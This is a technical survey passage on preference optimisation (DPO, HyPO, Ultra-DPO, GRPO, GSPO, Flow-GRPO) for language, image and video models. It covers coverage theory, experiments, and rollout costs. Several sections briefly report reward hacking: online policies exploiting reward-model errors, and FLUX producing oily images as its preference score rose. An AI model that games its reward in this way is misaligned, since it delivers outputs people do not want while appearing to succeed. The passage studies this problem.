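The proof that DPO needs global coverage is a counterexample with three outputs, where the reference policy never produces the third. The accuracy condition just allows a policy whose implied rewards for the first two are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Lower implied rewards mean lower probabilities, so with $\beta = 1$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.05$, the two outputs have only 95.1% of the probability that the best policy gives them, and the missing 4.9% goes to the third. Since the reference policy gives that output zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues give a similar counterexample for IPO and conjecture that other offline losses built on chosen and rejected outputs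 share the weakness.

The limit on the scores rules this out for online training. Writing out the KL divergence of the best policy for a learned reward $\hat r$ and applying Jensen's inequality to the normalising constant gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]\Big) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

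The policy cannot leave this neighbourhood of the reference policy, so only coverage inside it matters. The shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most proportional to

$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ with } \kappa = 2R'/\beta\ \text{ for online training}$$

The term $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is the reward error on outputs from the reference policy. The coverage constant converts it into the largest possible error on outputs from the trained policy, where outputs that were rare in the data may be common.

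This worst-case result shows that a policy can fit the data well and still be disastrous, but it does not predict that DPO will find such a policy. Suppose the policy in the three-output example is a table of three adjustable scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. Gradient descent from the reference policy then raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. It ends with probabilities of about 0.72, 0.19 and 0.08 for A, B and C, which is close to P. Q has the same loss, but gradient descent does not reach it from the reference policy. In a neural network, training does change C's score, as in the likelihood displacement described earlier.

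The guarantee for online training is also weaker than it looks. Song and colleagues acknowledge that online training fails on the same counterexample if the scores have no limit. They consider a limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. But even with the limit, the neighbourhood can be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence may reach 20, and $C_{\kappa}$ can grow exponentially with the divergence.

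The theorem's online method learns from the same fixed comparisons as DPO, and a frozen reward model scores the new samples. Its advantage over DPO comes from bounded scores and a KL penalty measured on the policy's own outputs, not from discovering better outputs. An output that the reference policy never produces keeps zero probability. Raheja and Pochhi restate the theorem with a different proof sketch, in which online methods do better by exploring regions missing from the data. They also define partial coverage as coverage of the best policy alone, which Song and colleagues conjecture is too weak for ordinary online training. The theorem therefore gives some support to the premise about coverage, but none to the premise that on-policy sampling overcomes the limits of the data.

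### Two ways to need less coverage

Global coverage is a requirement of DPO and IPO, and other ways of learning from a fixed file need less. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a method based on pessimism, which lowers the score of any output about which the data are uninformative:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r_{\text{fit}}(x,y) - \alpha\,\Gamma(x,y)$$

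Here $r_{\text{fit}}$ is the reward that best explains the comparisons, $\Gamma$ measures the uncertainty about the output, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. In the three-output example, C would score lower because no one has compared it with anything, and the trained policy would favour A.

Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that pessimistic offline training then produces a policy that falls short of any given policy by an amount that depends only on how well the data cover that given policy. If the data cover the best policy well, the trained policy comes close to it, even if the data cover everything else poorly. One version never does worse than the reference policy, whatever the coverage. However, if C is excellent, a pessimistic method will probably miss it. $\Gamma$ is also hard to estimate for a large network.

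Song and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Each update computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs, then samples new outputs from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence, which is added as a penalty with weight $\lambda$. The new outputs need no labels or reward model. In the example, any positive $\lambda$ favours P over Q. Among policies with an A-to-B ratio of 3.75, the one with the smallest KL divergence gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11, so C's probability stays close to its starting value.

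They first compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising posts, with language models from the Pythia family. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are means over three runs:

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO drifted much less than DPO and won more often. It also drifted less when training ran for five passes through the data.

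In a second test, on the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on the benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. HyPO also penalised length in this test, so the KL penalty may not account for all of HyPO's advantage.

HyPO's extra sampling makes it slower than DPO. A summarisation run took four to five hours instead of one to two, and a chat run took eighteen instead of three. HyPO's win rate on summaries also remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues infer that their theory may not fully explain why online training works, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the one implicit in DPO.

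### The same data in a different order

The experiments by Tang and colleagues are the main evidence against coverage as the explanation. They used four public preference datasets, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled all the data in place of human judges. The team then trained 770-million-parameter policies online and offline with the same IPO loss. Since every method eventually over-optimises, they compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

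To test whether coverage explains this, they shuffled the saved record of an online run. Training on the record in its original order reproduces that run. Shuffling keeps the same outputs and labels, so coverage doesn't change. Yet offline training on the shuffled record did little better than on the original dataset, except on general chat, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling didn't lower performance, but heavier shuffling clearly did.

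They examined four other explanations:

- **Data quality.** The team built a dataset in which the final policy of an online run had written both outputs of every pair. Offline training on these much better outputs improved the starting policy only slightly.
- **Accuracy as a judge.** A policy's implied reward can predict which of two outputs a judge will choose. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the preference dataset, and online policies stayed below 50% while producing better outputs. Among offline runs, accuracy had little to do with win rate.
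- **The loss function.** With a loss that only imitates the better output of each pair, online training kept its lead except on general chat. This time, however, the shuffled record matched the online run, so coverage could explain the gap.
- **Model size.** With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled record came much closer to online training on two of three datasets. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly.

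Tang and colleagues conclude that neither coverage nor quality alone can convincingly explain the gap, and point instead to how close the data are to the policy being trained. Pairs they generated from the starting policy and an online checkpoint after 800 updates worked better than pairs from the 800-update and 4,000-update checkpoints. A large difference in quality within each pair did not help by itself. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the team had first trained the starting policy to imitate the outputs in that dataset.

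In the main experiment, the file contained the right outputs, but offline training still did not match online training. This is a serious objection to the idea that having the right outputs in the file is enough. Theories based only on coverage ratios also cannot explain the effect of shuffling, because a ratio computed over a whole file does not depend on the file's order.

This result doesn't refute the theorem. No finite file covers all possible answers, and the theorem concerns what a good fit guarantees, whereas the order of the data affects how training proceeds. Tang and colleagues also use a kind of coverage to explain why the high-quality data failed. In theory, training on that dataset should have produced a policy better than the one that generated it. They suspect it didn't because the theory assumes a source that can produce every possible output, while the final online policy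 concentrates on a small part of the output space. Coverage still matters here, but mainly coverage of the model's current outputs, which change during training.

The experiments are also limited because they used models that were small by current standards, an automatic judge instead of human judges, and evaluation prompts from the training set.

### Gaps that remain with unlimited data

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, removed the shortage of data altogether. They compared DPO with RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, by which they mean the two-stage procedure that DPO replaced. Both methods receive unlimited comparisons of outputs from the reference policy and optimise perfectly. Any remaining difference comes from misspecification, which means that no setting of a network's parameters gives the right answer. The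 outcome depends on which network is too limited:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

When the policy network is too limited but the reward network is not, RLHF can still learn the exact reward and then look for the best policy that the policy network can represent. DPO has to express the reward through the policy network, so it looks for the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may not be the one that scores highest on the RLHF objective. Sampling new pairs online does not always help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring it closer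 to the RLHF objective. In another case, where both networks are too limited in equivalent ways, online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO.

Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model fit this pattern. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, but online DPO won when they trained the whole policy and only the last part of the reward model.

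RLHF may have a further advantage when data is limited. A reward model scores a finished answer, and its score may depend on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO trains the policy directly, and the policy generates answers one token at a time, so the probability of an early token must account for the likely continuations. This mixes the reward with the reference policy's token probabilities, which turns a simple reward into a complicated target. In a two-token task, Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ comparisons the squared error of reward learning can shrink like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

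The proof supports less than these figures suggest. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ exceeds roughly $d^2$, which is a million comparisons here. The faster rate for reward learning is proved for an estimator that directly restricts the number of features and is generally hard to compute. A more practical estimator has a guaranteed rate of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is weaker than $d/n$ at a million comparisons. In practice, the team did find that reward models predicted preferences better than DPO policies when only a few thousand comparisons were available.

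### Real labels, new outputs

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as learning from human judgements of outputs that the current policy may no longer produce. RLHF learns from outputs that the policy does produce, but a reward model estimates the labels. As the policy changes, DPO's data become less relevant and the reward model's scores less reliable.

They looked for both problems in a model trained on human comparisons of assistant dialogues. As expected, DPO's accuracy on unseen comparisons kept rising as the policy drifted, while the win rate of its outputs peaked and then fell. For RLHF, the reward score and the win rate rose together throughout the measured range, so the predicted failure didn't appear in that run. DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at low KL divergence. This conflicts with the pattern Tang and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in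 too many ways to identify the cause.

Ultra-DPO adds a second term to the DPO loss. The current policy generates several outputs for each prompt, and the score for each is its implied reward, $\beta_1 \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A KL penalty with a smaller constant, $\beta_2$, opposes this reward. Because $\beta_1$ is larger, together they push the policy further in the direction the human comparisons have already moved it. When $\beta_2$ was close to zero, the policy drifted sharply and its win rate fell.

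He and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with two preference datasets. GPT-5.2 compared each trained model's outputs with those of the model before preference training:

| Training | Win rate, assistant dialogues | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 69.3% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 73.3% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 77.9% |

Neither the offline nor the online methods were consistently better, but Ultra-DPO beat both. On the dialogue data, Ultra-DPO trained on half of the human labels beat every other method trained on all of them. He et al. also report that the online policies' accuracy on human comparisons eventually fell below 50%, which they take as a sign that the policies were exploiting errors in the reward model. This is weak evidence, because Tang et al. saw similarly low accuracy in online policies that produced better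 outputs.

New samples add no information about what people want. In the three-output example, gradient descent reached a policy that gives C a probability of 8%. C's implied reward under that policy is −0.18, below the average of 0.11 over the policy's own outputs. Ultra-DPO's second term would therefore lower C's probability, although no judge has ever seen C. He and colleagues accept that the method still depends on the quality and coverage of the human data and cannot make up for data that are too sparse or unrepresentative.

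### Theorem, tendency or overstatement

The theorem removes a guarantee for DPO and IPO but sets no maximum on what they can achieve, so it doesn't show that coverage caps offline training. Offline training does tend to be less dependable the further the desired outputs lie from the data, but this isn't a strict limit, mainly because models generalise.

Suppose the reward of A, B and C depends on a single feature, such as sharpness, which is 1 for B, 2 for A and 3 for C. The comparisons of A with B show that one unit of sharpness is worth 1.10 points. If the model's implied reward has the same form, C must be worth 1.10 points more than A. The best policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.54, 0.14 and 0.32, and DPO can find it without any comparisons that include C. The data only have to vary in every feature that affects the reward, which is far easier than containing every output.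 But if C is so sharp that it looks artificial, the same generalisation raises the probability of a bad image.

Song and colleagues showed both outcomes in simulations. In one, 100 outputs shared 16 features, and the 10,000 comparisons covered half of the outputs but left out the best one. DPO and online training both raised the probability of the best output, even as the probability of the preferred outputs in the data fell. In the other, 500 outputs had no features in common, and the data again covered half. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen outputs, although the data contained no information about their quality.

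Image and video models share features between outputs, so a model that learns to draw five fingers on a waving hand may well draw five on a hand holding chopsticks. How far such generalisation extends in image and video models is an open question, since all of these experiments used language models or simulations.

Developers can also choose comparisons to fill the gaps. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes a sampler that selects informative comparisons before training starts. Its guarantee does not depend on the coverage of the original data, and the method converges in two rounds. In the three-output example, comparing A with C would be enough. If A won 75% of those comparisons as well, P would be the only policy that fits. This is harder with real images because someone has to produce an output like C before anyone can judge it.

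## How group-based online reinforcement learning works

In online training, the policy generates new outputs, so nobody has to supply the missing ones. GRPO trains the policy on the differences between the outputs' scores within each group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for language models that solve mathematical problems, and developers of image and video models adapted it in 2025.

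### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "a hand holding chopsticks" and the policy samples eight images. An automatic checker gives 1 point for a correct grip and 0 for anything else, and only one image earns the point. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. An image's advantage is its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

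Here $r_i$ is the score of image $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean score of the $G$ images in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores.

The successful image has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the success has as much weight as the seven failures combined.

The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO measures the change against the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is the version that generated the group. For a language model, each token $t$ of output $i$ has its own probability ratio, and training maximises an average over all tokens and outputs:

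$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, four cases show what it does:

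| Output | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Still affects the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.1 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | Yes |
| Success | 1.3 | 3.44 | 3.17 | 3.17 | No |
| Failure | 0.7 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.30 | No |
| Failure | 1.3 | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.49 | Yes |

Once the probability of a success has risen by more than 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the objective. Nor does lowering the probability of a failure further once it has fallen by more than 20%. But if a failure has become more likely by accident, the update still lowers its probability.

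The penalty for drifting from the reference policy uses only the sampled token. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1$$

Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while the reference policy has 0.4 and 0.6. The estimate is 0.072 when the policy picks the first token and 0.095 when it picks the second. Its average over the policy's choices is 0.081, which equals the KL divergence. The plain log-ratio has the same average, but it is +0.41 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, so it is much noisier.

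In the original experiments, the DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made one update after each round of sampling. The current and old policies were therefore still identical when the gradient was computed, so every ratio was 1. The clip has an effect only when a team makes several updates from the same samples. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH test.

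### What the group average replaces

GRPO's clipped ratio comes from PPO, the older online algorithm. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished output. The advantage depends on whether the output is better than predicted. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token but its predictions must be accurate at every token.

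GRPO uses the group's average score as the prediction, which requires no training. A baseline like this is useful because raw scores are poor training signals. If every score lay between 10 and 11, training on raw scores would raise the probability of every sampled output, good or bad, and the better outputs would become more likely relative to the others only over many samples.

GRPO avoids the need for a value model but tends to use more samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a correct first step in a wrong solution becomes less likely along with the mistake. The DeepSeek team tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better than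 giving each answer a single score.

### Groups with equal scores

If all eight images fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. All the advantages are then 0, and the group affects the update only through the KL penalty.

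How often this happens depends on the success rate and the group size. The table gives the probability that a group is uniform, assuming independent samples and a reward of 0 or 1:

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 24 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 79% | 53% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 29% | 4% |

Prompts that are very hard or very easy for the current policy therefore waste most of their samples, and a prompt moves from one end of this table to the other as training succeeds. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) says that, for mathematics, DAPO keeps a group only if it has at least one right and one wrong answer. This keeps uniform groups out of the update but doesn't recover the compute used to generate them. At a success rate of 1%, a team would generate about 13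 groups of eight for each one it could use.

### GSPO's single ratio per output

GRPO scores whole outputs but computes a ratio for every token. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the ratio should cover the whole output, because that is what the reward judges and what the old policy sampled. The token ratios also vary a lot, and *ACLArena* (2026) notes that this variation can build up over long outputs and make the gradients unstable.

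Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio per output:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent, the ratio would be useless for long outputs. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the whole output would become about 21,000 times as likely, while $s_i$ would be 1.01.

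For example, suppose a successful three-token answer has token ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, GRPO drops the first token from the update because its ratio is over the limit of 1.2, and gives the others weights of 0.9 and 0.8. GSPO gives all three tokens the same ratio, $s_i \approx 1.026$, which is the cube root of their product, 1.08. If $s_i$ crosses the limit, GSPO drops the whole answer from the update.

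According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), sharing one ratio across tokens blurs which of them deserve the credit, and GSPO often needs tight clipping limits, which can slow learning. A variant, GSPO-token, allows a different advantage for each token. When the advantages are all the same, it is numerically identical to GSPO (*Glasseek*, 2026).

The new ratio may also not be the reason GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training on mathematics with a version that still clipped whole answers but did not weight them by the ratio. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. This was a preliminary test on one model, but it suggests that GSPO helps mainly by leaving out answers whose probability has changed too much.

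### Adding randomness to a flow model

A diffusion model samples each denoising step at random, so its steps can take the place of tokens, but a flow model's steps are normally deterministic. Let time $t$ run from 0 for a clean image $x_0$ to 1 for pure noise $x_1$. The noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. (The sign is the opposite of the prediction target described earlier because time runs towards the noise here.) To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the ordinary differential equation $dx_t = v\,dt$ backwards.

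*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why deterministic sampling is a problem for GRPO. The starting noise determines the whole path, so the policy doesn't explore along the way. The ratio also requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic sampler.

Their solution is a stochastic differential equation, which adds fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$ at every step:

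$$dx_t = \Big[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $dw$ is the random part. Added noise alone would leave the images too noisy, so the middle term removes a little more noise than usual. In that term, $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, as substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$ confirms. The term subtracts this noise because time runs backwards during generation. Liu and colleagues prove that, at every $t$, the noisy images have the same distribution as under the original equation. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, but with 40 steps the two samplers produced visually indistinguishable images.

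To see how this leads to a ratio, suppose a single pixel value is 0.8 at $t = 0.5$, the predicted velocity is 0.6 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.7. A deterministic step to $t = 0.4$ gives 0.74. The random step instead draws from a bell curve centred on 0.686, with a standard deviation of 0.221. Suppose it draws 0.9 and the finished image scores above the group's average. If an update changes the predicted velocity to 0.5, the centre of the bell curve moves to 0.699, slightly closer to 0.9. The ratio for this step is the height of the new curve at 0.9 divided by the height of the old one, about 1.05.

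The rest of the algorithm hardly changes. The objective averages over denoising steps instead of tokens, and every step on a path gets the same advantage. The KL penalty no longer needs an estimate from samples, because both policies' steps are bell curves of the same width. With centres $m_\theta$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$, the divergence for a step of length $\Delta t$ is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

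Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, published a similar conversion in the same month. Theirs covers diffusion and flow models, and they applied it to video as well as images. They made some different choices:

- All outputs for one prompt start from the same noise, so every difference within a group comes from the noise added on the way. With different starting noise, video training became unstable.
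- Each update leaves out a random 40% of the denoising steps. The earliest 30% of steps turned out to matter most, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all of them.
- When several reward models score an output, the method computes an advantage from each and adds the advantages, because the models use different scales.
- There is no KL penalty by default.

### What the rollouts cost

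A group of 24 images with 40 denoising steps each takes 960 passes through the network for one prompt, before any training on the results. Liu and colleagues cut this to 240 by using only 10 steps during training and returning to 40 for the finished model. The ten-step images have drifting colours and blurred details, but GRPO only depends on which images in a group are better than the others. Training ran more than four times as fast and reached the same reward. Using five steps brought no consistent further gain. Video still requires a lot of compute, and Xue and colleagues used 64 H800 GPUs for it, compared with eight for Stable Diffusion.

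Later work attacks the cost from several directions. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey a literature that had grown to more than 200 papers, and report these savings:

| Method | Change to the rollouts or the update | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| MixGRPO-Flash | Random steps only inside a moving window, fast deterministic steps elsewhere | 71% less training time |
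| BranchGRPO | Paths share their early steps, then branch | 55% less training time than DanceGRPO |
| DiffusionNFT | Trains on noised copies of finished images, split into good and bad | 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO |
| Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) | Ordinary flow training loss, weighted by advantage | 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO |

MixGRPO uses the step-by-step ratios only inside the window, which moves along the path during training until it has covered every step. BranchGRPO saves computation on the part that paths share and shows more clearly which steps matter. If two paths are identical up to a certain step and one ends in a better-drawn hand, the difference must have arisen after that step. Standard GRPO can't separate the effects of early steps, which set the layout, from those of late steps, which refine detail.

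DiffusionNFT and AWM make larger changes. They need only finished images and their scores, so the sampler can be deterministic and no step needs a probability. AWM's loss is

$$\hat A_i\,\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - v\|^2$$

where $v$ is the true velocity for a finished image that has had known noise added to it. Training lowers the prediction error on good images and raises it on bad ones. Another method, DGPO, replaces the policy gradient with a DPO-style loss on groups.

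The reported gains are weak evidence of which method is better because the starting scores differ, even for the same model. The survey reports that DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The starting scores probably differ because the teams generated images with different settings.

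### Noisy and saturated rewards

A reward function makes mistakes, and GRPO can magnify them. Suppose the policy draws a correct grip in 1% of images, and the checker gives a point to all of those but also to 2% of the wrong ones. About two thirds of the images with a point are then wrong. If one of these wrong images is the only one in its group of eight with a point, it still gets an advantage of +2.65.

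Reward models with continuous scores have a subtler problem, because dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between groups. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of four images. One group scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and the other 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Both have advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. The gaps of 0.001 in the second group may be only noise in the reward model, yet they affect training as strongly as the gaps of 0.01 in the first.

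This becomes worse as a reward model saturates, meaning that nearly all of the policy's outputs score close to the top of its range. When a checker that gives only 0 or 1 saturates, all the outputs in a group get the same score and training on those prompts stops. Continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so training continues on the tiny differences that remain. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages have the same spread however tightly the scores cluster, unless the scores' spread is small even compared with the constant added to the denominator. Only in that case would clustered scores push the gradient towards zero, the effect Liu, He and Li describe.

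The obvious remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation, which would make the second group's advantages a tenth of the first group's. But the division is also useful because it strengthens rare successes. Without it, the lone correct grip's advantage would drop from +2.65 to +0.875. Sun and colleagues remove the division within each group, raise the distance from the mean to a power greater than 1 to favour large differences, and rescale across the whole batch. On FLUX, their method scored 0.67 on GenEval, against 0.54 for DanceGRPO. Untrained FLUX scores about 0.66, so the method's lead on this test came mostly from avoiding damage.

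Another option is to widen the range of scores. Xue and colleagues generated up to 256 images per prompt and trained only on the eight best and eight worst. The policy learned in fewer updates, but each update required far more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* instead describes updating the reward model during training, using samples from the improved policy mixed with 10% older data.

### When the reward rises and the images get worse

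A policy can also learn to produce outputs that the reward model does score highly but people don't like. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX only on the preference score HPS-v2.1, that score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but the images took on an unnatural, oily look and the GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. When they added a second reward for matching the prompt, GenEval rose to 0.687 and HPS-v2.1 still improved, though by less.

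The KL penalty is the standard protection, and the two original papers disagree about it. Xue and colleagues left it out because they saw little difference. Liu and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal for some rewards. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks, with and without the penalty, and measured general quality on other prompts with DeQA, which detects distortions, and ImageReward, a preference model:

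| Reward in training | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object composition (before: 0.63) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text in the image (before: 0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, a preference model (before: 21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA and 0.87 on ImageReward. Training without the penalty badly damaged general image quality, because the rewards covered only composition and text, and a picture can match a prompt for four giraffes and still look bad. With the penalty, the model reached nearly the same task scores as without it, but training took longer.

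The PickScore rows help explain the disagreement. Quality held up without the penalty when the reward was a general preference model, and most of Xue and colleagues' rewards were of this broad kind. But without it, images from different starting noise converged on a single style and became nearly identical, which scores for individual images can't detect. A team that watches only average quality could therefore conclude that the penalty is unnecessary.

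### Stale samples and sensitive settings

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the samples are slightly off-policy. The ratio corrects for this by giving more weight to outputs that the current policy is more likely to produce than the policy that generated them. This correction, called importance sampling, becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also uses importance sampling to train flow models on off-policy samples.

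The clip is supposed to limit how far the policy moves, but it works less well for flow models. According to Liu, He and Li, the developers of the GRPO-Guard method found that the ratios in Flow-GRPO drift below 1 during training. Some drift is unavoidable, because the average logarithm of the ratio over the old policy's samples is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The drift makes a clip centred on 1 lopsided, because a good image's ratio has further to rise before it reaches the upper limit. GRPO-Guard divides each ratio by the average ratio to centre them on 1 again.

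Results also depend heavily on how much noise the sampler adds. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. With $a = 0.1$, the images in a group were too similar and the reward rose slowly, while 0.7 worked well and 1.0 was no better. Values above 1.0 degraded the images so much that they all scored zero and training failed. Xue and colleagues define the noise level differently, and above 0.3 on their scale the trained model sometimes produced noisy images.

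Usable reward models for video are hard to find. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, note that reliable judgements of motion and continuity are scarce and expensive, so developers rely on learned evaluators that may be biased. Xue and colleagues rejected one video reward model because its scores were unstable and another because its individual ratings were inaccurate. They chose a third, VideoAlign, but dropped its rating of how well a video matches the prompt because that was also unstable. They therefore rewarded their video policy only for picture and motion quality.

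## What on-policy exploration finds and what it misses

The third premise of the case for a combined loop is that on-policy sampling gets past the limits of the dataset. It did in the chopsticks example, where one image in eight showed a correct grip and GRPO could reinforce it, although the preference file contained no such image. But the model could already draw that grip occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether online training can also get past the limits of the model. "Discovery" can refer to either result, and sometimes to learning what the model gets wrong.

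### Three meanings of discovery

| What sampling brings to light | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the current policy makes | The model no longer draws sixth fingers but now fuses the thumb with the chopsticks | Reviewers find the fault in fresh samples, and the dataset has few or no examples of it |
| Good outputs that the policy produces rarely | Correct grips rise from one image in eight to seven in eight | First attempts succeed more often, but the original model could solve nearly the same prompts if it had many attempts |
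| Good outputs that the policy practically never produced | A left-handed grip, absent from thousands of earlier samples, becomes routine | The trained model solves prompts in a few attempts that the original model fails in very many |

Researchers use "sharpening" for training that makes rare good outputs common, and "extending abilities" or "unlocking abilities" for training that elicits good outputs the model practically never produced before.

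The usual way to tell these two apart is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $m$ of $n$ samples are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

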